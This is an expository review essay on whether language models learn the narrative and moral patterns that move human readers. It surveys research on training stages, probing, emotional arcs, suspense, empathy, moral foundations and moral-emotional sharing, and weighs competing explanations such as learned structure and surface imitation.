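# Whether language models learn the narrative and moral patterns that move people

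## What is claimed, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. These models write stories that readers find moving, argue persuasively and give moral verdicts that many people find sensible, although no programmer wrote rules for pity or blame into them. A common explanation is that learning to predict human text also taught them the narrative and moral patterns that move people. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "patterns" and "taught" mean.

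Here is a quarrel at work, told as a list of events:

> In March, Dana wrote a sales report. Mark covered two of her shifts so she could finish it. On Monday, Mark presented the report to their director and did not mention Dana. On Wednesday, the director promoted Mark. On Thursday, Dana shouted at Mark in front of the office.

And here is Dana's own telling:

> On Thursday I shouted at Mark in front of the office. In March I had written a sales report. On Monday Mark presented it to our director, and I waited for him to mention me. He did not. On Wednesday the director promoted him.

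The second version uses nearly the same vocabulary but arranges the story differently. The outburst comes before the reasons, the reader learns that Dana sat waiting for her name, and the two shifts are no longer mentioned. Most readers will probably side with Dana more readily this time. These changes are to structural features, which are properties of how a text is organised that survive a change of wording. They would remain if Dana's version were rewritten in the stiff prose of a personnel file. Surface features are properties of the wording itself, such as vocabulary, register or length. Writing that Mark "shamelessly" presented the report changes the surface but not the order of events or the point of view.

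Who harms whom is also part of the structure. Swapping the two names throughout the list changes no other word except a pronoun, but it makes Mark the one with a grievance.

Moral framing means presenting an event so that it invites a particular verdict, such as sympathy or blame. It can work through either route: the single word "shamelessly" is enough to frame an event, but Dana's telling also does so with almost no words of that kind. So an experiment in which a model responds to framing doesn't by itself show which route produced the response.

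Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Stories Are to Entertain*, drew a similar distinction earlier in the study of stories. They separated event structure, the order in which things happen in the story's world, from discourse structure, the order in which the text presents them. An author can rearrange events, leave some out, or give the reader direct access to a character's intentions. In the world of a mystery story, their example, the murderer acquires a motive and a weapon, kills, and then the detective arrives. The text usually opens after the murder and holds back at least one crucial fact until near the end to make the reader curious. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, call much the same pair fabula and discourse.

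Neither pair lines up exactly with structure and surface. For Liu and colleagues, "discourse" includes style, and who harms whom belongs to the fabula. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) adopted a closer working definition in *StoryScope*, which compares human and machine fiction. They separate narrative features, such as plot, character agency and the order of time, from style, which covers word choice and sentence structure. In practice, changing a narrative feature takes a structural rewrite, while editing the sentences is enough to change style. The two categories were still hard to separate. To get a purely narrative set, they had to remove 39 features from their style category and then eight more that had turned up in other categories. *Heart-felt Narratives* (2024) acknowledges that style is naturally intertwined with content, and counts the vividness of emotional language as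 style but not the choice of emotion.

### Four claims in one

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, state the general claim in a strong form. Models, they argue, absorb protagonists, antagonists, underdogs and the rhythm of tension and resolution from human writing, and reproduce them later although nobody targeted these things in training. They set this apart from the familiar fact that models copy the vocabulary and tone of their training text. Theirs is a review of other people's experiments in support of a hypothesis, and the hypothesis bundles together several things that can be true or false separately:

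1. Representation: the model's internal state differs between a text that has the pattern and an otherwise similar text that lacks it.
2. Judgement: when someone asks the model who was in the wrong, its answer changes with the pattern and stays put when only the wording changes.
3. Writing: the model uses the pattern in its own stories and arguments when the request did not ask for it.
4. Effect: the pattern is what moves the reader, as opposed to the length, fluency or warm vocabulary that may come with it.

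Some of these claims could hold for a model while others fail. Its internal state might represent that Mark took credit for Dana's work while its verdict depends on the word "shouted". *Represented but misread* (2026) studies this kind of gap between what a model represents and what it reads out. A model might also judge quarrels much as people do but write lifeless fiction. Or it might often open stories with an outburst because so many existing stories do, and this habit might have no effect on how it judges anyone.

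Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, frame their work around a related contrast between an internal conceptual structure and "moral mimicry", the superficial matching of linguistic patterns. That contrast concerns representation and judgement, whereas the claim about effect is partly about people, so measurements on a model alone cannot settle it.

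### Emotion in the text and emotion in the reader

The feeling that a text evokes can be completely different from the feeling it depicts. For an experiment in *Event Schemas, Story Schemas, and Story Grammars*, Brewer and Lichtenstein (1981) wrote a story called "The Trip Home". Sam Levine, a district attorney, gets into his car at six o'clock. Across the street, a man presses a button that starts a ten-minute timer on a bomb hidden in the car. Levine is tired and dreads the drive. He takes a shortcut, stops to pull a stone out of a wheel, sees that it is 6:09, and drives on. He arrives home and walks indoors, and then the car explodes. The reader knows about the bomb throughout the drive, but Levine doesn't, so he never has a reason to be afraid.

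One version of the story left out the planting of the bomb and described it only after the explosion, which replaces suspense with surprise. Another had no bomb, and Levine drove home. Levine's tiredness and dread could be the same in every version, so a program that labelled his emotions could return the same answer for all of them. Brewer and Lichtenstein instead asked readers to rate their own suspense and surprise after each of the four pages.

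Most computational research has studied the emotion depicted in texts. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, list four things a study might measure: the emotion an author felt, the emotion the author expressed, the emotion a reader perceives in the author, and the emotion the reader feels in response. They write that most datasets try to capture expressed emotion. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) observes that most work takes only the writer's or the reader's perspective, and that few studies compare the two. An early exception is the corpus in *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017), which has separate annotations for the emotions of writers and readers.

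In *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that computational work on literature has mainly characterised the feeling represented in the text. They also explain why asking readers leaves some difficulties. Excerpts tend to grow more intense towards the end, so a model that always guesses this pattern can appear to follow the reader's response. A model that relies on emotional words can also appear to do so, except where the words don't match the situation, as when a sentence full of negative words describes a threat passing, or a formally cheerful announcement makes the reader uneasy.

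If a model correctly labels a character as sad, that is evidence that it can recognize depicted emotion. Showing that it has learned what saddens readers requires separate evidence. The same distinction applies to morals, since a narrator may confess to guilt over something that readers readily forgive.

### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts a large collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Formally, it reduces the average of

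$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented one such run in full, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its first stage.

The formula has no term for sympathy. Pretraining might still teach it, the argument goes, because knowing how a writer or character feels helps to predict the text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a frustrated customer, who phrases things differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character, who makes different choices from a calm one.

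A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, followed by rambling text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties.

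Instruction tuning makes the pretrained model more like an assistant by applying the same next-token objective to prepared examples of requests and good answers. Preference training comes next. In the classic method, people compare alternative answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they favour, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the compared pairs. Preference training thus uses judgements of whole answers, whereas instruction tuning trains the model to predict each token of a given answer. Many recent models also get reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

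"Without explicit training" means something different at each of these stages.

In pretraining, nobody labelled any text as moving or any character as wronged, but the text was still selected. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues scored web pages with a quality classifier. Its positive examples came from chatbot conversations, instruction data and a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and its negative examples were general web text. They then repeated high-scoring pages and dropped low-scoring ones. Their illustrative curve discards the bottom 40 per cent and repeats the top 5 per cent seven times. The classifier has no category for feeling, but it favours helpful, explanatory writing.

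Some base models have been trained on more than ordinary human text. The Olmo 3 base models go through a stage after pretraining called midtraining, which uses about 100 billion tokens. Roughly 6 billion of those are instruction data, and more are worked examples of reasoning. If such a model replies sympathetically to Dana, pretraining on ordinary human text is only one possible source of that response.

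With instruction tuning, the phrase can mean at most that nobody stated a rule. Example answers that are kind to distressed users demonstrate kindness, whether or not anyone describes them that way. The phrase fits preference training least well. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to practise and stop overthinking, and the other begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful. If raters tend to choose the warmer reply, training will reward warmth and push the model towards it, even if nobody states a rule and the raters have never heard the word "empathy". Lambert credits this stage with the "warm, and engaging" answers that users now expect.

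Rigby and colleagues note, as a problem for their own hypothesis, that the model people talk to has been repeatedly retrained on human judgements since it learned from the corpus, which makes it hard to attribute its storytelling habits to the corpus. It is no safer to attribute them to the retraining, because, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, developers cannot specify an assistant's behaviour for every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. A warm reply from a finished assistant could therefore come from either the corpus or the retraining.

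It helps when developers release a copy of a model after each training stage. *Represented but misread* uses several such models. OLMo 2 7B is available as a base model and then after instruction tuning, preference training and a final round of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B adds a useful variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning.

### Reading and changing the internal state

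As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers who have the model's parameters can inspect these activations to study what the model represents without relying on its answers.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the text from the activations. Yu and colleagues build a basic version in a way that is short enough to write out. Take a set of texts $A$ that describe, say, violations of care (one of the categories of moral concern in Moral Foundations Theory) and a contrasting set $B$. Record the activation $h$ at the last token of each text, average within each set, and subtract:

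$$v = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B.$$

Scaled to length one, $v$ is a direction in the space of activations. For a new text with activation $h$, the product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ lies along that direction. A high score means the text resembles set $A$ in whatever respect separated the two sets.

"Whatever respect" is the weak point. If the texts in $A$ also contain more words like "cruel", the direction may track the words. Sofroniew and colleagues took some precautions against this sort of thing. For each of 171 emotion words they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. (Because the labels describe what a character feels, the resulting directions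 start out as measures of depicted emotion.)

They then tried the probes on prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. One comes from a user whose coworker took credit for a project and was promoted for it. That prompt also contains the words "I want to scream", so the probes could be responding to the wording. A stricter test uses a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one controlled respect. Sofroniew and colleagues come close to this with a sentence about taking a painkiller in which only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

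A probe can show that information is present in the activations. It cannot show that the model does anything with it. For that, researchers use steering: they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model is running,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and watch whether the output changes. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the other way. If adding a "care" direction makes a model judge Mark more harshly, then that direction can influence its judgements. Whether the model relies on it when nobody is pushing is a separate matter, and a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output somehow. Comparing against equally strong pushes in unrelated directions deals with the disturbance. Removing the direction, and checking whether the model still tells the two versions of the quarrel apart, comes closer to testing reliance.

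## The story and moral patterns that move human readers

Before probing a model for the patterns that move people, researchers should check that those patterns do move people. The evidence for some of the best-known patterns is weaker than their fame suggests. Many of the studies measure downloads, star ratings or retweets, which are related to being moved but not the same thing. Only some of them change a text to see whether readers respond differently.

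### Emotional arcs and reversals

An emotional arc is the rise and fall of positive and negative feeling in a story. In *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (2016), Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues computed the arcs of 1,327 English books, mostly fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. They slid a 10,000-word window through each book and averaged the happiness scores of the words inside it, using a dictionary of such scores. They concluded that six shapes dominate the results: a rise ("rags to riches"), a fall ("tragedy"), fall-rise ("man in a hole"), rise-fall ("Icarus"), rise-fall-rise ("Cinderella") and fall-rise-fall ("Oedipus").

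The full set of six comes from singular value decomposition, which finds a few basic curves, or modes, whose weighted sums reproduce all the arcs as closely as possible. A book can have a positive or negative weight on each mode, so three modes give six shapes. Reagan and colleagues also grouped the arcs using two other methods, which recovered most of the shapes, but they don't describe a Cinderella group for either.

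It isn't obvious how much this reveals about storytelling. Suppose that the feeling in a book merely wandered, with each stretch a little happier or sadder than the one before, at random. Let $t$ run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and subtract each curve's average. The three largest modes of such random walks are

$$\cos(\pi t), \quad \cos(2\pi t), \quad \cos(3\pi t).$$

These are a fall, a fall-rise and a fall-rise-fall. Upside down, they are the other three arcs.

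Reagan and colleagues compared the real books with shuffled versions and with nonsense that a simple word-sequence model generated from each book. The real arcs were much more coherent, so books have slow swings of feeling that random words lack. But the researchers chose not to compare the arcs with random walks, so the six shapes may just be the simplest ways for a slow curve to bend.

Books with an Icarus arc, an Oedipus arc or two "man in a hole" arcs in a row had the most downloads. The researchers call downloads a rough proxy for success and note that a few very popular books influence the result. The collection is also rough, and includes at least one book that isn't a story. That book, a defence of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, is one of the two closest to pure "rags to riches".

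Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, cite the six arcs as a pattern that did not predict success, but Reagan and colleagues read their own download figures differently. Knight and colleagues thought whole-story shapes were too coarse, so they counted reversals, the points where a story turns from good to bad fortune or back. Their method again averages the positivity of words in a moving window. An algorithm then splits the curve into upward and downward trends to find the number of reversals and their average size.

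| Stories | Sample | Measure of success | Difference between fewest and most reversals | Variation explained by number and size of reversals alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3,713 | IMDb rating | 1.4 stars | 2.1% |
| TV episodes | 19,339 | IMDb rating | 0.35 stars | 0.3% |
| Novels | 8,663 | Gutenberg downloads | 110% more | 1.8% |
| GoFundMe pitches | 1,133 | reaching the goal | 39 percentage points | 1.1% (an approximate equivalent) |

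The fourth column compares extremes. A more ordinary comparison is between two films that differ by one standard deviation, or about three reversals. With budget, genre, length and other factors held equal, the film with more reversals rates 0.085 stars higher. This effect is small, since film ratings typically vary by about one star, but it appeared in all four media. It was even smaller, but still present, between episodes of the same TV series, which have much the same writers and audience.

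Knight and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't establish cause. The measurement also has a problem. A reversal of fortune is a structural feature, but the software detects a change in the proportion of cheerful and gloomy words, so the curve goes up if a villain celebrates.

### Suspense

Suspense researchers have more often changed the text or what readers know, then asked readers what they felt. *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the human ratings from four such studies, as a later section discusses. The four studies use different theories of what suspense is.

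According to Brewer and Lichtenstein's structural-affect theory, suspense comes from how a text arranges events. An initiating event raises the prospect of a significant outcome, and the text then delays that outcome. In their example story, someone plants a bomb in a car, and the drive home delays the outcome. Brewer and Ohtsuka (1988) tested the theory by having readers rate suspense at five points in American and Hungarian short stories.

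Gerrig and Bernardo (1994) treated the reader as someone trying to solve the hero's problem. In their account, suspense depends on how many solutions remain and how hard they are to reach. Participants at Yale and the University of the Philippines read excerpts from a James Bond novel that differed in details such as whether Bond had a useful object with him. They rated both his chance of escape and their own suspense from 1 to 7. The variations lowered suspense, but never below the middle of the scale, so participants found Bond's danger fairly suspenseful in every version.

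Lehne and Koelsch (2015) consider uncertainty and anticipation about what happens next essential to suspense. Their participants read a shortened version of E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* in 65 segments and rated its suspense as they read, which gives a curve of suspense for a whole story.

People can feel suspense when they reread a story and know how it ends, which is a familiar difficulty for any account of suspense that relies on uncertainty. Delatorre and colleagues (2018) studied this by telling some readers the ending in advance. They also varied whether the ending was good or bad and whether the story was written in a journalistic or a novelistic style. This design is unusually useful here because the style can change while the events stay the same.

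The theories disagree about the reader's mental process, but they all explain suspense by the same structural features of the text: what has happened, what could still happen and how much the reader knows. The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers so few stories.

### Narrative style and empathy

*Heart-felt Narratives* is about empathy for the narrator of a personal story. Its taxonomy, HEART, sorts the elements that might produce empathy into four groups. Character identification includes how much the narrator develops, how vulnerable they appear and how vividly they express emotion. Plot covers plot volume (how many events there are and how much they matter), emotional shifts, and whether the main conflict resolves. The other two groups are point of view and the vividness of the setting.

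The researchers took 874 stories from social media, podcasts, crowdsourcing and conversations with an AI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rated each story for the elements. Then 2,624 people each read one story, about three readers per story, and filled in a standard questionnaire on how much they empathized with it.

When the researchers split the stories into high and low on each of nine features, only character development and plot volume were associated with significantly more empathy (p = 0.03 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons). Shifts of emotion, the HEART feature closest to Knight and colleagues' reversals, had no significant association. A second analysis, which took individual readers into account, found that vivid emotion predicted "transportation", the sense of being absorbed in a story, which in turn predicted empathy. Vividness was more strongly associated with empathy in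 readers who described themselves as generally empathetic. Having been through something similar to the narrator also predicted empathy, though less strongly than transportation did.

None of this involved changing a story, so eventful stories may draw more sympathy simply because more happened to their tellers that deserves it. The ratings of the elements are also not very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.44 for character development, 0.33 for plot volume and 0.27 for vivid emotion. The two experts agreed with each other little better, and their agreement on vivid emotion was only 0.21. Earlier, smaller studies that varied features such as point of view had mixed results.

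Character development and plot volume are structural features, but vividness depends mostly on wording. A writer can make the same grief more or less vivid by choosing different sentences.

### Several moral foundations, or one template of harm

Moral Foundations Theory, associated mainly with the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later candidate. Its proponents think that people are born ready to acquire all of these and that cultures develop them to different degrees. Care and fairness protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called "binding" foundations, and Smith (2014) describes the argument that they are valuable because they unite individuals into families, communities and societies. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) found that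 American liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on the five original concerns.

If this is right, a writer can frame one event in several ways. In the quarrel over the sales report, Mark hurt Dana (care), took credit for her work (fairness) and let down a colleague (loyalty). Someone who cares more about authority might be more troubled that Dana shouted at Mark in front of the office.

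The framing should then work best on people who hold the foundation it appeals to. In an experiment that PsyPost reported, researchers randomly assigned people to read one of two versions of a message supporting abortion rights. The first version focused on autonomy, rights and harm to individuals, and the second on the sanctity of the family, social order and purity. Liberals were significantly less willing to share the second version. Conservatives did not react differently to the two versions, although the theory predicts that they would be more responsive to the language in the second.

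The main rival to moral foundations theory is the theory of dyadic morality, defended by Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein. In their view, people make every moral judgement by comparing an event with one template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. Gray and Schein accept that people talk about loyalty and purity, but they think these are different ways of seeing harm, and that people disagree morally because they disagree about who is vulnerable and what damages them.

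The main disagreement is over whether people see some acts as wrong but harmless. Haidt used a vignette in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and neither regrets it. Many people call this wrong but struggle to explain why, which seems to show a concern for sanctity even without a victim. Gray and Schein reply that participants didn't believe the act was harmless, even if the experimenter said it was. They and Adrian Ward found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to see victims in supposedly victimless offences, which suggests that people perceive a victim automatically and have to make an effort to discount it. Gray has also objected that the standard purity scenarios are much stranger than the standard harm scenarios, so differences in how people judge them may only reflect strangeness. Defenders of moral foundations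 theory can answer that if "harm" includes damage to a soul or a nation, it excludes very little.

What each theory would have a model learn matters more here than which theory is right. The dyadic template is about who harms whom, so it is clearly structural. The foundations could be structural too, since betrayal is a relation between people, but researchers often identify them in large collections of text by counting words from a list. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, compared such lists with trained classifiers and a small OpenAI model on tweets that people had labelled. The methods were right about whether a tweet had moral content 68 to 76 per cent of the time, but none was right about which foundation it expressed more than 55 per cent of the time.

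### Moral-emotional words and sharing

The most heavily tested moral pattern is about words. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one dictionary of moral words and one of emotional words, and called a word moral-emotional if it appeared in both, as "hate" does. They then modelled the expected number of retweets as

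$$E[\text{retweets}] = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \dots),$$

where $m$ is the number of moral-emotional words and the dots stand for purely moral words, purely emotional words and things like the author's number of followers. The quantity $e^{\beta_1}$ is the incidence rate ratio, the factor by which expected retweets multiply with each extra word. It came out at 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change, or about 20 per cent more retweets per word. Purely moral words made no significant difference for two of the topics.

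The effect of moral-emotional words on retweets depended on the topic and on whether the words were positive or negative. For same-sex marriage, each positive word multiplied expected retweets by 1.92, while each negative one multiplied them by 0.87. For climate change, the increase in retweets came from negative words. A fixed list of powerful words would therefore be a poor guide to what spreads.

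Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results on the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections totalling 380,471 tweets. The effect appeared in two of them, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The COVID-19 effect disappeared when they added the original paper's controls. In tweets about the #MeToo movement, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9 per cent fewer retweets.

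They then replaced the moral-emotional words with something absurd, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. "XYZ contagion" was statistically significant in four of the six collections. As a single predictor it beat the count of moral-emotional words in five. Burton and colleagues don't believe in the power of the letter X, of course. Their point is that in data this large and messy almost anything can correlate with sharing, so a significant correlation, even one that turns up again in new data, is weak evidence of a cause. (They also ran the analysis with many combinations of controls and excluded outliers. Depending on the choices, the moral-emotional effect could be positive, negative or absent.)

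In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study in a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages and found a ratio of 1.15. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations, the ratio was 1.12, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.06 to 1.19. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that the effect doesn't generalise, although two of the four researchers also worked on the 2017 paper. It doesn't resolve the problem of XYZ contagion, because it only adds more tweets.

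*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants in total. Adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more inclined to share them. The experiments measured stated intentions, so they don't confirm the 12 per cent figure, but they do make it hard to maintain that the wording has no effect. They provided only mixed evidence that briefly reminding people of their political identity increased sharing.

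Cheng and colleagues used a language model rather than a word list to judge whether a tweet had moral content. Moral content, judged this way, predicted more retweets in seven of the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 papers, with a ratio of 3.73 in one case. If this result holds up, some of the effect comes from a message's meaning and not just its vocabulary. They report that the effects are several times larger than with dictionaries, but the comparison is not quite consistent. Their dictionary figures for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 ratios for *purely moral* words, while those for COVID-19, #MeToo and the Mueller investigation match Burton and colleagues' ratios for *moral-emotional* words.

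### One victim or many

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one specific person in need than to a large number of anonymous people. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid participants five dollars for an unrelated task and then showed them a charity appeal. In one experiment, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43. The samples were small, with fewer than two hundred people per experiment.

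A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average identifiable victim effect of r = 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed it, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and ran a preregistered replication with about a thousand people online. Identifiability explained essentially none of the variation in donations ($\eta_p^2$ = 0.000, with an upper bound of 0.003). Donations in the replication were hypothetical, whereas participants in the original study gave up real money, so identifiability could still affect real giving. But a story about one person, such as Rokia, does not raise donations as reliably as fundraisers commonly believe.

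### Ranking the patterns

The order below reflects how likely it is that the pattern itself causes the response. It ignores how large the response is.

| Pattern | Best reason to believe it | Main doubt | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent who intentionally harms a victim draws blame | both moral theories accept it | whether all wrongs fit the template | structural |
| Moral-emotional words increase sharing | preregistered experiments by Brady and Van Bavel, plus a meta-analysis | small effect, and sharing isn't the same as being moved | wording |
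| A threat with a delayed outcome creates suspense | studies that vary the text or what readers know | few stories | structural |
| Reversals of fortune make stories more successful | same direction in four media | correlational | structural, but measured through words |
| Character development, plot volume and vivid emotion increase empathy | 2,624 readers in *Heart-felt Narratives* | correlational, with unreliable ratings | the first two structural, vividness mostly wording |
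| Matching the audience's moral foundations persuades | a randomised experiment | worked on liberals only | framing, by either route |
| One identifiable victim attracts more help than many | randomised experiments with real money | large replication found nothing | structural |
| Some of the six arcs are more popular | Gutenberg downloads | a few popular books may drive it | structural, but measured through words |

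The top two could reasonably swap places, since agreement between rival theorists and a meta-analysis are different kinds of evidence. It seems harder to dispute that the pattern with the most data behind it concerns word choice, while claims about the shape of whole stories rest largely on correlations. A model could therefore learn one of the best-documented ways of affecting people without learning anything about how stories work.

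## Three explanations for model text that moves people

When a language model comforts someone like Dana, whose colleague took credit for her report, people explain its success in three ways. The learned-structure explanation is that during pretraining the model learned how people feel and judge, because this helps it predict what they write. The surface-imitation explanation is that the model reproduces wording common in comforting replies. The approval explanation is that people rated many earlier replies, and later training kept what they liked. The first two explanations each have papers devoted to defending them, but the approval explanation mostly comes up in passing.

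### Learned structure

Sofroniew and colleagues observe that AI assistants express enthusiasm, frustration and concern. They allow that this might be "a form of shallow pattern-matching", but think it plausibly goes deeper, because knowing how a customer or a character feels helps a model predict the text. They presume that models also learn to represent other human conditions, such as hunger, fatigue and disorientation.

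Some information theory makes the argument more exact and also shows where it stops. Let $C$ be the text so far and $Y$ the next token. The model condenses $C$ into an internal state, $S$. The lowest average loss it can reach from $S$ is the entropy $H(Y \mid S)$, which measures how uncertain the next token still is. The cost of condensing is

$$H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid C) = I(Y; C \mid S),$$

the information about the next token that is in the text but missing from the internal state. If Dana's anger makes some continuations likelier and $S$ contains no trace of it, this quantity is above zero, and training pushes the model to reduce it. But if she has just written "I am furious", that phrase may predict her next words as well as any deeper estimate of her mood would, and a model that notices only the phrase loses nothing. So prediction rewards modelling a feeling only to the extent that the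 feeling changes the text in ways that easier cues don't give away.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the argument with an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third believe the propositions in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy.

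That is probably close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token is one proposition and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. After five propositions, an ideal guesser can go wrong only on authors who believe everything but happen to have drawn all five from the same set. Authors who believe everything do that with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$, and they wrote a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is $1 - 1/48$, or 97.9 per cent. The network learned to identify the type of author without being trained to, because that was the most useful thing to know about an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time.

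Writers have beliefs, desires and intentions. The model has only their text, but Andreas argues that to continue it well, the model must infer these. For example, a sentence might begin "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is". Hardly anyone believes this, but a plausible continuation depends on what else such a person would believe.

Product reviews come closer to this report's subject because they record people's reactions. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable, and this unit predicted ratings the network had never seen with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce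 a representation the network was not explicitly trained to form. However, favourable reviews are full of favourable words, so the experiment is poor evidence that the representation is structural.

Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about morality. People pass on moral norms largely through language, and Yu and colleagues cite Li and Tomasello's theory that language also helps people establish and revise those norms. If this is right, a large collection of human text contains much of moral life itself, such as accusations, excuses and apologies, as well as descriptions of it. Yu and colleagues studied the internal directions that correspond to moral foundations and conclude that models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language". In their view, moral structure can emerge from the statistics of language alone.

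Fiction may be the richest source of such material. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, suggests that novels show whole causal chains, from a character's private feelings through actions to social consequences, and show characters misjudging each other and later discovering their mistakes. This suggestion is partly a conjecture about why AI companies have taken such legal risks to obtain novels. But Elkins also cites a controlled comparison by Roland and So, which found that the language model BERT handled personal pronouns, dialogue and modal reasoning better when its training text included fiction as well as Wikipedia.

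The prediction argument works best for writers and characters, whose feelings affect the words on the page. It works less well for readers, because a short story isn't usually followed by a description of someone crying over it. A model can therefore predict the story without predicting how readers will react.

A model could still learn about readers in two ways. Some text, such as reviews and comment threads, records their reactions. Authors also choose their words for an effect, so a model of the author's intentions would indirectly include the reader. To predict a mystery story, for example, a model needs to learn that the crucial fact will stay hidden until near the end. But it could learn this as a habit of mystery writers without representing the curiosity that the habit is meant to produce.

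### Surface imitation

Andreas gives an example of failed imitation. A 2022 version of GPT-3 was continuing a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. The model wrote that it was her favourite food, that she always made it for the narrator as a child, and that after her death the narrator couldn't bear to eat it. Each sentence sounds like grief, but the story contradicts itself. Current models seldom contradict themselves so plainly, but a defender of the surface imitation explanation can say that they are still only imitating and that their failures are just harder to notice.

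Bender and Koller (2020) make the theoretical case in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. Training text contains only the expressions, and they argue that no amount of it contains enough information to recover the relation. They compare the problem to training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then asking the model to run one.

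Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk easily. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help.

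Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear example, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models in 2026 do far better, but many of them have also learned from images and human ratings. The argument is about learning from text alone, so their improvement doesn't directly refute it.

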